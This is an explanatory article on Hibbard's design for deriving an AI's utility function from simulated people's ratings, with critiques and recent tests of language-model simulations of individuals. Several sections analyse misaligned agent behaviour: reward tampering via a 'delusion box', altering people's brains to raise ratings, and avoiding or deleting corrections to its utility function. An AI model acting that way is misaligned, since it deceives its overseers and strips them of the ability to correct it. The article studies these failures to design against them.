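# Utility functions built from estimated human values, and whether human values can be represented by one

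## The idea of giving a machine human values as its utility function

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible future a number, with higher numbers for better futures. Economists use utility functions to describe what people want. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use them to specify what a machine will pursue. The machine predicts where each of its possible actions would lead and takes the one whose predicted outcome has the highest number. If the numbers are wrong, a capable machine will effectively pursue the wrong outcome.

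In 2012 Bill Hibbard, an emeritus senior scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, proposed basing a machine's utility function on people's ratings. One program would learn a model of the world that includes a model of each person in it. A second program would show these modelled people possible futures, ask each of them for a rating between 0 and 1, and act to bring about the futures they rate highly. Hibbard gave the equations in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* and conceded that the resulting estimate of human values has problems. It is unclear how well a modelled person's ratings represent what the real person cares about, or whether a utility function can represent human values at all.

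### Agents, futures and lotteries

An agent is anything that takes in observations and sends out actions, including people, animals and programs. A future is a complete course of events that an agent's actions may lead to. Hibbard represents a future as an alternating sequence of actions and observations, because an agent never has any other information.

An agent seldom knows which future an action will bring, so each action amounts to a lottery, a set of possible futures with a probability for each. To compare two actions, the agent multiplies the utility of each future by its probability and adds up the products for each action. The sum is the action's expected utility, the average utility it would bring if the same situation arose many times.

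Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of an armed police robot that sees a hitman aim a gun at a victim. The hitman and the victim may each end up dead, wounded or unhurt, which makes nine possible futures.

| Future | Utility | Probability if the robot shoots | Probability if it holds fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim unhurt, hitman unhurt | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Victim unhurt, hitman wounded | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0 |
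| Victim unhurt, hitman dead | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Victim wounded, hitman unhurt | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Victim wounded, hitman wounded | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Victim wounded, hitman dead | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Victim dead, hitman unhurt | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| Victim dead, hitman wounded | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Victim dead, hitman dead | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Expected utility** | | **0.764** | **0.36** |

The robot chooses to shoot. If it shoots, by far the most likely future is a dead hitman and an unhurt victim, which contributes 0.70 × 0.8 = 0.56 to the total. If it holds fire, the most likely future is a dead victim, which contributes 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.14.

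The utility column contains an ethical judgment that better predictions can't settle, and the decision depends on it. The victim's fate accounts for 0.8 of the scale and the hitman's for 0.2. If the two lives counted equally and the probabilities stayed the same, shooting would score about 0.55 and holding fire 0.60, so the robot would hold fire. Its decision changes when the victim's share of the scale falls below roughly 53 percent.

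Choosing by expected utility has some mathematical justification. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if someone's preferences among lotteries meet four conditions, there is a utility function whose expected values rank the lotteries exactly as the preferences do. Such a function is said to represent the preferences. Listing utilities for nine futures is easy, but an agent acting in the world would need one for every future it might bring about.

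### Why nobody can write the numbers down

Hibbard illustrates the difficulty of giving a machine only a few general instructions. He imagines the head of a company whose AI system understands its customers, and society, better than any person could. The head tells it to maximise profits, realises that this might permit terrible things, and adds that it must not harm anyone. The system asks what he means by harm, and whether it includes driving hard bargains or lobbying the government. If the system is generous to everybody, the company will fail and the stockholders will be harmed by losing their money.

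Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics have the same problem. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm, and the police robot breaks it whatever it does. A utility function can handle such conflicts by grading futures according to how many rules the agent breaks and how badly, but someone has to supply the grades.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, argued that people are in no position to give a machine human values as its utility function. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They ask the reader to imagine a genie that will return in fifty years, demand a set of moral principles and enforce it throughout the universe for ever. Two properties make this "Golem Genie" dangerous. It has enormous power, so it finds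 methods no human would think of, and it is literal, so it follows the exact specification without filling in what a listener with common sense would assume. Told to maximise pleasure, it might cover the universe with tiny minds that replay one blissful moment. Told to minimise human suffering, it could succeed by painlessly killing everyone. Told to satisfy human desires, it might rewire people to want only to lie on the ground, which may be easier than building a world that suits them.

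Muehlhauser and Helm think that adding a rule such as "do not harm humans" doesn't help much. If the rule stands outside the machine's goals, it is an obstacle to them, and a machine cleverer than its designers will find a way round it. If the rule is one of the goals, somebody must define "harm" and "humans" exactly. Defining harm as pain in the nervous system, for instance, brings back the problems of the pleasure maximiser. Muehlhauser and Helm argue from examples and concede that they cannot show that every moral theory would fail. They leave a long list of theories for the reader to test.

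Their other argument, the one Hibbard took up, is a survey of psychology. In its best-known experiment, in 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed men pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the man to explain his choice. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give him the rejected photograph instead. Few of the men noticed, and those who didn't gave reasons for a choice they had never made. One said he liked the woman's smile, though the woman he had picked was solemn.

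Later work makes the result less stark. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* recounts that the original participants called out the swap in only 13 percent of trials, but it also presents evidence from behaviour and pupil size that people detect swaps covertly. In a Singaporean replication, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 32 people faced five swaps each and objected on the spot to 16.9 percent of them. However, 24 of the 32 reported a manipulation either during the task or when asked afterwards whether there had been any problems. So people may be more aware of what they chose than the 13 percent suggests. The finding that people invent explanations still stands, and that is the part that matters for anyone who hopes to write values down, because a written statement of values is mostly explanation.

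The rest of the survey supports the same conclusion. Surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of one patient's brain. When researchers showed the word "walk" to the right half only, he got up. Asked why, he said he wanted a drink from the fridge, answering with the left half, which had not seen the word. Other experiments found that moral judgments shift with the smell of fresh bread or with whether people feel clean. Neuroscientists have found at least two valuation processes in the brain, one driven by habit and one by goals. The brain also tends to encode value relative to a moving reference point.

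Muehlhauser and Helm conclude from this that human values are "dynamic, complex, and difficult to specify". Hibbard interprets this as the stronger claim that people cannot write down their own values accurately. In an exchange of letters, *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2012) agreed on the stronger claim, holding that any summary of values a person could write would be inaccurate.

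They disagreed about what to do next. Muehlhauser and Helm wanted to work out what people would value if they knew more and had reflected longer. They also hoped that the brain's goal-driven process might contain something like a consistent utility function, which habit and other processes keep from showing in behaviour. They presented this as a conjecture in 2012.

### Learning values the way programs learned to translate

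Hibbard started from machine translation. Linguists had spent generations formulating the rules of languages, but programs built on those rules translated badly. Programs that learned statistically from large samples of speech and writing did better. People speak their language well without being able to state its rules, and Hibbard thought that values might be similar, so that a machine could learn them from human behaviour even though nobody can state them.

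In Hibbard's proposal, the modelled person never has to state a principle. They rate a large number of concrete futures, which would never have occurred to anyone drawing up a list of values. This fits the psychology fairly well, because the men in the photograph experiment had no difficulty choosing a face but went wrong when they had to explain their choice, and Hibbard's method relies on choices rather than explanations. The method is more exposed to the findings about bread and cleanliness. If a person's judgments shift with the smell of the room, a faithful model of that person will give ratings that shift too.

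Muehlhauser and Helm had already objected to machines that learn ethics from examples. They retell an anecdote about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks among trees. The network did well, but somebody then noticed that all the photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those without on a cloudy one, so it had learned to tell the weather. A program that learns values from cases may learn a similarly accidental pattern, and a very powerful machine would soon create situations unlike any case in its training. They inferred that a machine's goals must be explicit to be safe, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that nobody can make human values explicit.

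The objection still counts against Hibbard's analogy. A translation program can be checked against human translators, and readers usually notice garbled sentences. There is no comparable set of correct ratings for futures that nobody has seen, and a mistaken rating directly affects which actions the machine chooses.

In his exchange with Muehlhauser, Hibbard argued that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn what humans value. Muehlhauser replied that capability does not imply motivation, since a machine may understand people perfectly and use that knowledge to manipulate them. Both points seem right, and they don't conflict. Hibbard's construction addresses Muehlhauser's point by defining the acting agent's utility function as what the program has learned about human values, so no separate step is needed to make the agent care about them. This doesn't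 settle whether the definition captures the right thing.

### Which comes first

This leaves what Hibbard called a "chicken-and-egg problem". Learning human values accurately takes a powerful AI system, but such a system is safe only if it already has human values to work from.

Hibbard's solution is to split the work between two agents. The first watches people for a period set by its designers, then reports a world model, a program that predicts how its surroundings, including people, will behave. It takes no other action. If it only watched people among themselves, it wouldn't learn how they respond to an AI system's actions, so Hibbard has many separate, human-level AI agents interact with people while it observes. The second agent, which acts in the world, is created only when the world model is ready.

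Hibbard offers a proof that the learner will do nothing except report accurately. The learner scores each candidate program by how well it explains the recorded observations, with a preference for shorter programs. The record is complete before the calculation begins, so no report can alter it, and the learner can get a higher score only by finding a better program. The learner also does not predict what people will do with its report, so it cannot slant the report to influence them.

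The proof is sound for the learner as defined, but that learner finds its answer by searching through every program up to a certain length. Hibbard says the equations of the full design can't be computed exactly with the resources of this universe. A real learner would have to approximate, and the proof does not cover its approximations. The design also assumes that the helper agents are safe. Hibbard calls them safe because each deals with a single person and none communicates with the others, so none can build up a picture of society as a whole. That limits the damage they could do but doesn't give them good values, so the circularity is reduced but not fully removed.

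Muehlhauser had raised a different worry in the letters, that nobody knows precisely what "learn human values and satisfy them" means. The phrase leaves open who counts as human, what a value is, and how to combine the values of different people. Hibbard stipulates an answer to each question in his paper. The designers draw up a list of people, a person's value for a future is the number that the model of that person outputs when queried, and the agent combines the numbers by a kind of average. The proposal depends mostly on the second stipulation, and both of the flaws that Hibbard admitted concern it.

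### The two admitted flaws

One objection is that the modelled person visualises a future without experiencing it, and so judges what it would be like to live there from a display and with present values. The other is that human values do not meet the conditions under which a utility function can represent preferences, so the ratings may not correspond to anything the person consistently wants. Hibbard replied that every sane human gives extinction nearly the lowest possible value, so an agent built on such ratings would never cause it, even if the estimate is wrong in every other way.

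## How the utility function is computed from model humans

Hibbard's first agent ends by reporting a single program, which is the second agent's only source of knowledge about people. Before the second agent can act, it needs utility values for the futures that the program predicts. Equations 8 to 12 of the 2012 paper compute these values. The hardest choice in defining them is whether to question people as they will be in the future or as they are today.

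### Choosing a world model

The first agent's score for a candidate program $q$ is the probability that $q$ would have produced the record of observations, $h_0$, multiplied by a penalty for length:

$$\lambda(h_0) = \operatorname{argmax}_{q}\; P(h_0 \mid q)\cdot 4^{-|q|}$$

Here $|q|$ is the program's length in bits, and $\lambda(h_0)$ is the program with the highest score. In Hibbard's toy example, a program emits 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, so it produces the observations 1, 0, 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. Every extra bit of length divides the score by four, so a program ten bits longer than another scores higher only if it makes the observations about a million times more probable. The search is finite because a program that lists the observations produces them with probability 1, and any longer program must score lower.

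The agent uses the winning program as its world model and discards the rest. Hibbard took his framework from Marcus Hutter's theory of an ideal agent, which keeps every program that fits the record and gives shorter ones more weight, but no finite computation can do this. Hibbard's single program can include randomness, so it can predict that a person will probably say one thing but might say another. But if two programs explain the record almost equally well and differ on what people care about, the agent still uses only the winning one.

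The second agent plans with this model. The value of a course of events $h$ is its utility now plus the value of the best continuation, which a discount $\gamma$ slightly below 1 reduces:

$$v(h) = u(h) + \gamma \max_{a} v(ha)$$

The term $v(ha)$ averages over the observations that might follow action $a$. The agent counts utility at every time step in a possible future, and it plans as if it will keep choosing actions by its present utility function. Hibbard wants $\gamma$ close to 1 so that long-term consequences count. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a result 100 steps away keeps about 37 percent of its weight, while at 0.9 it keeps almost none.

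### From observations to the state of the world

An agent whose utility function $u$ is defined directly on its observations could do well by corrupting them. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter what it observes, and argued that an agent rewarded through its observations will use it. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed computing utility from the agent's world model instead. He gives his dogs as an example. He can't see or hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about how they are even when he isn't observing them.

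An agent with such a utility function gets less utility if it blinds itself. In one example in Hibbard's book, the agent scores a point whenever its action matches a hidden variable. It can average 0.875 points per step by watching, but averages 0.5 with the delusion box on because it has to guess. Hibbard himself says this is an example and not a general proof, and Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) make the same point in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*.

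The same observations usually fit several courses of events inside the world model, so equation 8 averages over them:

$$u(h') = \sum_{z'} P(z' \mid h', q_0)\; u_0(h', z')$$

Here $q_0$ is the world model, $h'$ is what the agent would do and observe, and each $z'$ is one course of events in the model that fits $h'$. Suppose that, given the observations, a patient has either recovered (probability 0.7, utility 0.9) or relapsed (probability 0.3, utility 0.2). The utility is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The agent still needs $u_0$, the utility of a course of events whose details are all known, which it gets from people.

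### Asking the people who will live there

A model human is the part of the world model that predicts what a particular person would say and do. The second agent questions the model humans through the channel that the helper agents used with the real people, so it doesn't have to locate a person's values inside the program, which Hibbard says nobody knows how to do. The models of parents or guardians answer for small children.

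In the first version of the calculation, the agent runs the world model forward to some point in a future and asks the model human there to rate its recent experience from 0 to 1. The answer is uncertain, so equation 9 averages over the possible answers:

$$u_d(z')(h_d(z')) = \frac{\sum_{z''} P(z'' \mid z')\; w(z'')}{\sum_{z''} P(z'' \mid z')}$$

The letter $d$ stands for the person and $h_d(z')$ for what has happened to them. Each $z''$ is a continuation in which the agent asks its question and gets the answer $w(z'')$ within a time limit. If the model human answers 0.8 with probability 0.6, answers 0.3 with probability 0.3, and gives no answer with probability 0.1, the answers contribute 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.57. Dividing by 0.9, the probability of getting any answer, gives a rating of about 0.63.

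The division treats silent people as if they would have answered like the others. This is harmless if they are busy, but much less so if they are silent because something terrible has happened to them. If silence counted as 0, the rating would be 0.57. For someone who is certain not to answer, the denominator is zero and the equation gives no number. Hibbard's book partly addresses this by assigning 0 to anyone who is dead when the question is asked.

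Equation 9 has one advantage, which is that the model human rates the future while experiencing it, using the values it has by then. But the agent can change those values.

Suppose that the agent can either cure a painful disease, after which people would rate their lives at 0.7, or operate on everyone's brain so that they rate anything at 1.0. An agent following equation 9 would operate. The world model predicts the effects of both, and the equation does not distinguish a rating that rose because life improved from one that rose because the person changed. Hibbard credits Daniel Dewey with describing this kind of failure in agents that learn from rewards. Hibbard's own 2001 proposal, that machines learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language and treat it as their reward, had the same flaw. He later conceded that such a machine might alter people to make them express more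 happiness.

### Asking the people of today

The repair is to take the judge from the present:

$$u_d(z_0)(h_d(z')) = \frac{\sum_{z''} P(z'' \mid z_0)\; w(z'')}{\sum_{z''} P(z'' \mid z_0)}$$

Equation 10 uses the same arithmetic as before, but the questioning starts from $z_0$, the course of events up to the present, instead of from $z'$. The agent runs two copies of the world model. The first stays at the present and contains the model human of today, while the second has run on into the future. A linking program turns the model human's words and actions into movements of a viewpoint in the second copy, and turns what can be seen and heard from that viewpoint into input for the first copy. The model human explores this way until it gives a number.

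If the agent now considers the brain surgery, today's model human evaluates a future in which the patients say they are delighted, and presumably rates it very low. The agent can't raise this rating by altering anyone, because the model human represents a person as they were before the agent acted. Curing the disease therefore gets the higher rating.

People might well disagree about milder changes to their values, such as an education that leaves everyone more patient. *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (Hibbard, 2019) calls it an interesting question how current people would value futures in which their values have changed. Hibbard's design leaves the answer to the model humans.

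The agent is also unsure about the present, since the record may not show details such as a person's mood. Equation 11 therefore averages the person's ratings over their possible present states, weighted by probability. If a woman is equally likely to be rested or exhausted, and would rate a future at 0.7 if rested and 0.5 if exhausted, her rating is 0.6.

The repair introduces the first flaw that Hibbard admitted, which is that the judge visualises the future and no longer lives in it. The display also covers only a short interval at the end of the course of events $z'$. The agent collects utility at every time step, so this restriction is less severe than it sounds. A future that lasts fifty years gets a long series of ratings, each from a display of the latest moments, and a war in year ten lowers the ratings of year ten even if year fifty is peaceful. But the agent only adds up these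 ratings, and no model human ever judges the whole future. Two cities may look identical in the display although one grew rich by trade and the other by theft. A model human that cares about the difference would have to find traces of it in the scene, perhaps by exploring an archive or asking the inhabitants.

*Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, a companion paper by Hibbard, describes a fuller display for human engineers who want to see what a proposed AI system would do. It combines Google Earth with Vis5D, a program that lets scientists explore weather simulations in three dimensions and over time. The engineers could zoom in on any place, animate everything between the present and the end of the simulation, and view several simulated futures side by side. Equation 10 doesn't rule out giving the model humans such a display, though doing so would make an already impossible calculation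 larger.

Other researchers have proposed the same fix. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) describe agents that simulate the results of their actions and judge them by the current or initial reward function, the rule that assigns a reward to each state of the world. They call this "an elegant solution" to the problem of agents tampering with their reward function, and list work by Hibbard from 2012 among its sources. In the paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007 and work out what it requires. One of their assumptions is that the reward function is private to the agent, meaning that it does not itself affect the world.

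People act on their values, so those values can't be close to private in the way that a reward function stored on a computer may be. Equation 10 removes the agent's gain from making people easier to please, but the agent may still gain from what altered people would do. For example, if today's model humans rate a peaceful city highly, the agent can produce one by making its inhabitants docile. The model humans will lower their ratings for this only if the display shows the docility.

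### Combining the ratings

Equation 12 turns the ratings of all the people on the designers' list $D$ into one number:

$$u_0(h', z') = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} f\big(u_d(h_0)(h_d(z'))\big)$$

Without the function $f$, this would be a plain average. Hibbard argues that averaging balances the interests of different people and smooths out inconsistencies in how individuals assign values. The smoothing works for errors that differ from person to person, but if everybody overrates sunny scenes, their average value will be too high.

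Hibbard accepts that no rigorous basis exists for adding up different people's ratings, which may not even be utilities in the strict sense. But if ratings can't be combined, the agent can serve only one person, who would then be a dictator. He therefore uses a fixed scale, so that each person contributes between 0 and 1 to the sum, and compares this to the democratic principle of "one person, one vote".

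The comparison with voting is only partly right, because the scale limits each person's influence without making it equal. A person's influence on the choice between two futures depends on the difference between their ratings of them. Someone who rates one future 1.0 and the other 0.0 counts ten times as much as someone who rates them 0.5 and 0.4. Suppose that one person rates the first future 1.0 and the second 0.0, while nine people rate the first 0.4 and the second 0.5. The second future would win a vote by nine to one, but the first has the higher sum, 4.6 to 4.5. That may be the right result if the one person really has ten times as much at stake. It is wrong if that person merely tends to use the ends of scales, and we can't tell which is the case from the ratings alone. Hibbard notes that someone who gives every future the same rating has no effect on the choice, which is the clearest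 difference between ratings and votes.

The function $f$ puts more weight on the people who give the lowest ratings. It rises over the whole scale, but more slowly at higher ratings, so an increase near the bottom adds more than an equal increase near the top. Hibbard doesn't choose a particular function, but $f(x) = (3x - x^2)/2$ meets his conditions. With this function, raising a person's rating from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.135 to the sum, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.065.

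He arrived at $f$ as a compromise with the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities should be to the greatest benefit of the least well-off. Taken literally, this means ranking futures by their lowest rating. The three rules can disagree even when only three people rate three futures:

| Ratings by three people | Plain average | Average with $f$ | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.0, 0.2 | **0.73** | 0.76 | 0.20 |
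| 0.85, 0.85, 0.4 | 0.70 | **0.78** | 0.40 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.72 | **0.60** |

Hibbard rejected using the lowest rating partly because even the most progressive societies help people other than the worst off. It would also fail if a single inconsolable person rated every future at 0, because the agent would then have no basis for choosing between futures. He likens $f$ to progressive taxation. In 2019 he called it "a hack" and added that there seem to be no good theoretical answers.

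He also offers $f$ as a protection for minorities. Suppose that oppressing a minority would raise the majority's ratings from 0.7 to 0.9 and lower the minority's from 0.8 to 0. Under the plain average, the agent would accept this whenever the minority makes up less than 20 percent of the people. With the function above, the threshold drops to about 14 percent. A more sharply curved function would lower it further, but a small enough minority would still lose if the majority gained anything. Hibbard acknowledges the danger, noting that the Nazis came to power in a democracy, but he considers the general population more trustworthy than a set of rules that a few people interpret.

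As a side effect, the curve makes a given difference count up to three times as much at the bottom of the scale as at the top. Someone who habitually gives low numbers therefore has more influence than someone equally well off who gives high ones.

An average over everyone does not have to impose a single way of life, as Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in a reply reported by Gardels in *Human-Compatible AI*. If a machine maximises the sum of everybody's utilities and an action affects only Chinese people, he said, its choice will reflect only their values. The argument also applies to equation 12 as long as unaffected people rate the two futures equally. If they care how strangers live, their ratings count as much as the strangers' do.

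The later book keeps the steps of the 2012 paper and renumbers them:

| Step | 2012 paper | Book |
|---|---|---|
| Average over courses of events that fit the observations | 8 | 6.9, 7.12 |
| Rating by the person living in the future | 9 | 7.7 |
| Rating by the person of today | 10 | 7.9 |
| Average over possible present states of that person | 11 | 7.10 |
| Combination of people's ratings | 12 | 7.15 |

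The book's main change is to the notation, where the utility function takes the time of judging as an argument separate from the record used to build the world model and from the future being judged. The agent normally sets this time to the present.

### Who counts, and for how long

The list $D$ contains the people who exist when the designers create the second agent. If it included everyone alive in the future, the agent could raise the average by creating contented people. For example, if ten people rate a future at 0.5, adding ninety who rate it at 1.0 would raise the average to 0.95. A fixed list prevents this, but it also means that people born later count only as far as those on the list care about them.

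Deaths raise a similar problem. Suppose three people give ratings of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, an average of 0.63. If the dead were left out of the average, the third person's death would raise it to 0.9, and the agent would have a reason to cause that death. Hibbard therefore counts the dead with a rating of 0, so the death would instead lower the average to 0.6.

The list of humans and their values both need to be updated over time. Hibbard asks whether anyone would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries, and concludes that the agent must periodically learn a new world model and question the people living at that time. He suggests that the list's current members decide by consensus who counts as human, so that new kinds of beings could be added.

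Relearning brings back part of the problem that equation 10 removed, because the agent's current utility function may favour futures in which relearning never happens. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its task is to bring diamonds to a goal area, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user corrects the mistake if the agent passes the user's square, and two other squares let the agent change the rewards itself. An ordinary reward-maximising agent makes both objects rewarding and collects both.

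If the agent judges futures by its current reward function, the outcome depends on how it plans. An agent that foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as if its current reward function will guide all its later actions has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it gathers diamonds.

Hibbard's planning equation puts his agent in the same position as the diamond-gathering agent, because it uses today's utility function to pick the best action at every later step. As long as the agent plans this way, it gains nothing from blocking the next update. In his book, Hibbard is less confident about agents in general, and warns that an agent might calculate that it can best serve its current utility function by deleting the updates from its own definition. A world model detailed enough to predict billions of people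 may well include the agent's own computer and update schedule, and an agent that used this knowledge in its plans would have a reason to interfere with the updates.

Even an agent that never interferes will change people by running much of their world, and at the next update it questions the people it has changed. Everitt and colleagues discuss a design that avoids this, in which the agent works out which reward function it would have ended up with if it had followed a fixed, cautious course of action, and pursues that one. In Hibbard's setting, this would mean questioning people as they would have been without the agent's influence. The longer the agent runs, the less evidence there would be about what those people are like.

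### Films of possible lives

Seven years after Hibbard's paper, Russell (2019) explained preferences in a similar way in *Human Compatible*. He imagines you watching two films of lives you might lead, each detailed enough that it "constitutes a virtual experience". You could then say which you prefer, or that you have no preference. Hibbard welcomed the agreement as a form of vindication, though he prefers interactive displays to films, having worked on them since the 1980s. He also concedes that his paper should have cited research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from how they act.

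Apart from interactivity, Russell's films differ from equation 10 in that the viewer sees a whole life, while Hibbard's model human sees a short interval at a time. Russell's viewer judges a life of their own, whereas Hibbard sometimes asks for a rating of the person's own history and sometimes of the whole world on display. Russell also stipulates a virtual experience, which assumes away most of the gap between visualising something and experiencing it. Hibbard has to accept that gap as a flaw.

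The viewer also has the easier task of choosing between two films. The choice shows which life the viewer prefers, but not by how much. Hibbard needs to know how much because he adds up ratings across people, so he asks for numbers. Russell needs to know this too once his machine has to trade off one person's preferences against another's. He provisionally proposes treating everyone equally, which leaves open how to put their preferences on a common scale.

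The two designs differ most in how they handle uncertainty. Russell's machine starts out uncertain about what people want, learns from their behaviour, and lets people switch it off because they may know something it doesn't. He advises designers to always give some probability to every logically possible set of preferences. Hibbard replied that his agent does this "using Bayesian logic", but it does so only while it is choosing a world model. After that, it considers other accounts of what people want only if the chosen program gives them some probability. The agent then acts on an average of the ratings, and nothing in equations 8 to 12 makes it more cautious when those ratings are uncertain.

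## Whether a model of a person answers as the person would

Equation 10 works only if a model human rates a future as the real person would after exploring the same display. This matters because Hibbard considers accurately learned human values the key to keeping an agent from taking harmful steps toward its goal. Researchers can now test this condition roughly, using programs that imitate particular people.

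### Predicting answers and inferring values

Hibbard's agent predicts what people would say if it asked them. Most research on learning values has instead used inverse reinforcement learning, usually assuming that people act more or less rationally. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that what people want can't be inferred from their behaviour alone.

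A person can be modelled as a combination of a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's errors and biases. An observer sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A man who eats chocolate every evening may like chocolate and be good at getting what he likes, or he may hate it and be so bad at pursuing his aims that he always does the opposite. This theorem is trivial to prove, since one possible planner produces the person's actual behaviour whatever the person wants. More data can't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. An agent that tries to serve the person anyway has no safe course of action, because whatever it does, its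 loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss possible.

The usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations, as Hibbard's first agent does by penalising long programs. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. Some absurd explanations are about as short as possible, such as that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way, or that they want to perform exactly the actions they perform. Each adds only a few lines to a description of the behaviour itself. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart that reverses everything the person wants, adds a planner that pursues the opposite of its goals, and so predicts the same behaviour. The counterpart is hardly any longer, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish a person's wants from their opposites.

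These results assume a programming language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are longer than the absurd ones. A sensible explanation would have to specify how strongly each bias affects each choice and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The argument about mirror images doesn't need the conjecture. To get further, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which concern what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People can understand one another because they share many of these assumptions.

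Asking for a rating avoids most of the problem, because a rating is itself behaviour and equation 10 only requires a prediction of it. Two completely different accounts of what a woman wants may both predict that she will answer 0.7, so the agent doesn't have to choose between them.

But the agent then treats 0.7 as a measure of how good the future is by her values. This assumes that she understands the display, knows her own values and reports them honestly, which is also a normative assumption. It is much milder than those needed to interpret everything a person does, and most of us would accept it for everyday questions. It is harder to accept where answers depend on how someone asks. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's statements about their own values changed with the order of the questions, and they conclude that people's own accounts don't settle what their values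 are either. In Hibbard's design, a rating might similarly depend on what the model human looks at first.

### How close simulations come

The nearest thing to a model of a person today is a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict how text continues. Researchers give it information about a person, ask it to answer questions as that person would, and compare its answers with the person's own.

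Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, did this for 1,052 adults in the United States. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours about their life and views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, took a personality test, played five games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, which showed how well people reproduce their own answers.

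The original analysis is known for an accuracy of 85 percent on the survey. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, this means 85 percent of the rate at which participants agreed with themselves, and not that 85 percent of the predictions were right. A revision from 2026, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for the main simulations, gives the plain rates:

| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
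|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and answers to other survey questions | 72.8% |
| The same information, with a smaller model trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers, two weeks apart | 79.5% |

Guessing the most common answer every time, with no information about the individual, would score 75 percent on the measure that produced the well-known 85 percent. A better measure is how much of the gap between that guess and the person's own consistency a simulation closes. Given the interview and the other survey answers, Claude closed about two thirds of it, which is a substantial result. Part of this comes from looking up answers, since the interviews state the answer to about one survey question in ten, even though Park and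 colleagues removed 27 questions that overlapped with the interview. For another four in ten, the interviews give some basis for an inference. For instance, someone who mentions being enrolled in school probably has no supervisor at work. Three of the study's researchers have since founded a company that develops such simulations, though they designed the study and collected the data before that.

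The simulations did worse in the games, where participants weighed their own gain against somebody else's. In the dictator game, where one player decides how much of a sum to share with another, the average error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.29 with the interview and survey answers and 0.27 with only demographic details. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and the participants' own choices differed by 0.21 between the two occasions. Knowing a person's life story didn't help predict how they would make this trade-off. Hibbard asks people for ratings, not costly choices, so the survey is the closer comparison, but many of the futures he wants rated involve trade-offs of this kind.

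Results are also worse when the questions are new. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested "digital twins", language models given a detailed record of one person. Its 19 new studies involved 1,784 people who had already answered more than 500 questions, and covered 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring by algorithm. An answer one point off on a seven-point scale counted as 0.833 accurate. Accuracy averaged 0.748 for the twins, 0.746 for models given only demographic details, 0.734 for models told nothing about the person, and 0.629 for random answers.

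The twins were somewhat better at telling people apart than models given only demographic details. The correlation between people's answers and those of their models averaged 0.20 for the twins and 0.145 for the demographic models. It would be close to 1 if the people who gave higher answers also had models that gave higher answers. An earlier test of twins built from the same people's answers found an accuracy equal to 88 percent of the people's own consistency, but it included no comparison with models given only demographic details.

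Peng and colleagues mostly used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. They also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the results were no better overall. Centaur, a version of the language model Llama trained to predict human behaviour, did worse than GPT as a basis for twins. Peng and colleagues caution that the reason may be the underlying Llama model, the way they formatted the questions, or the unfamiliar material.

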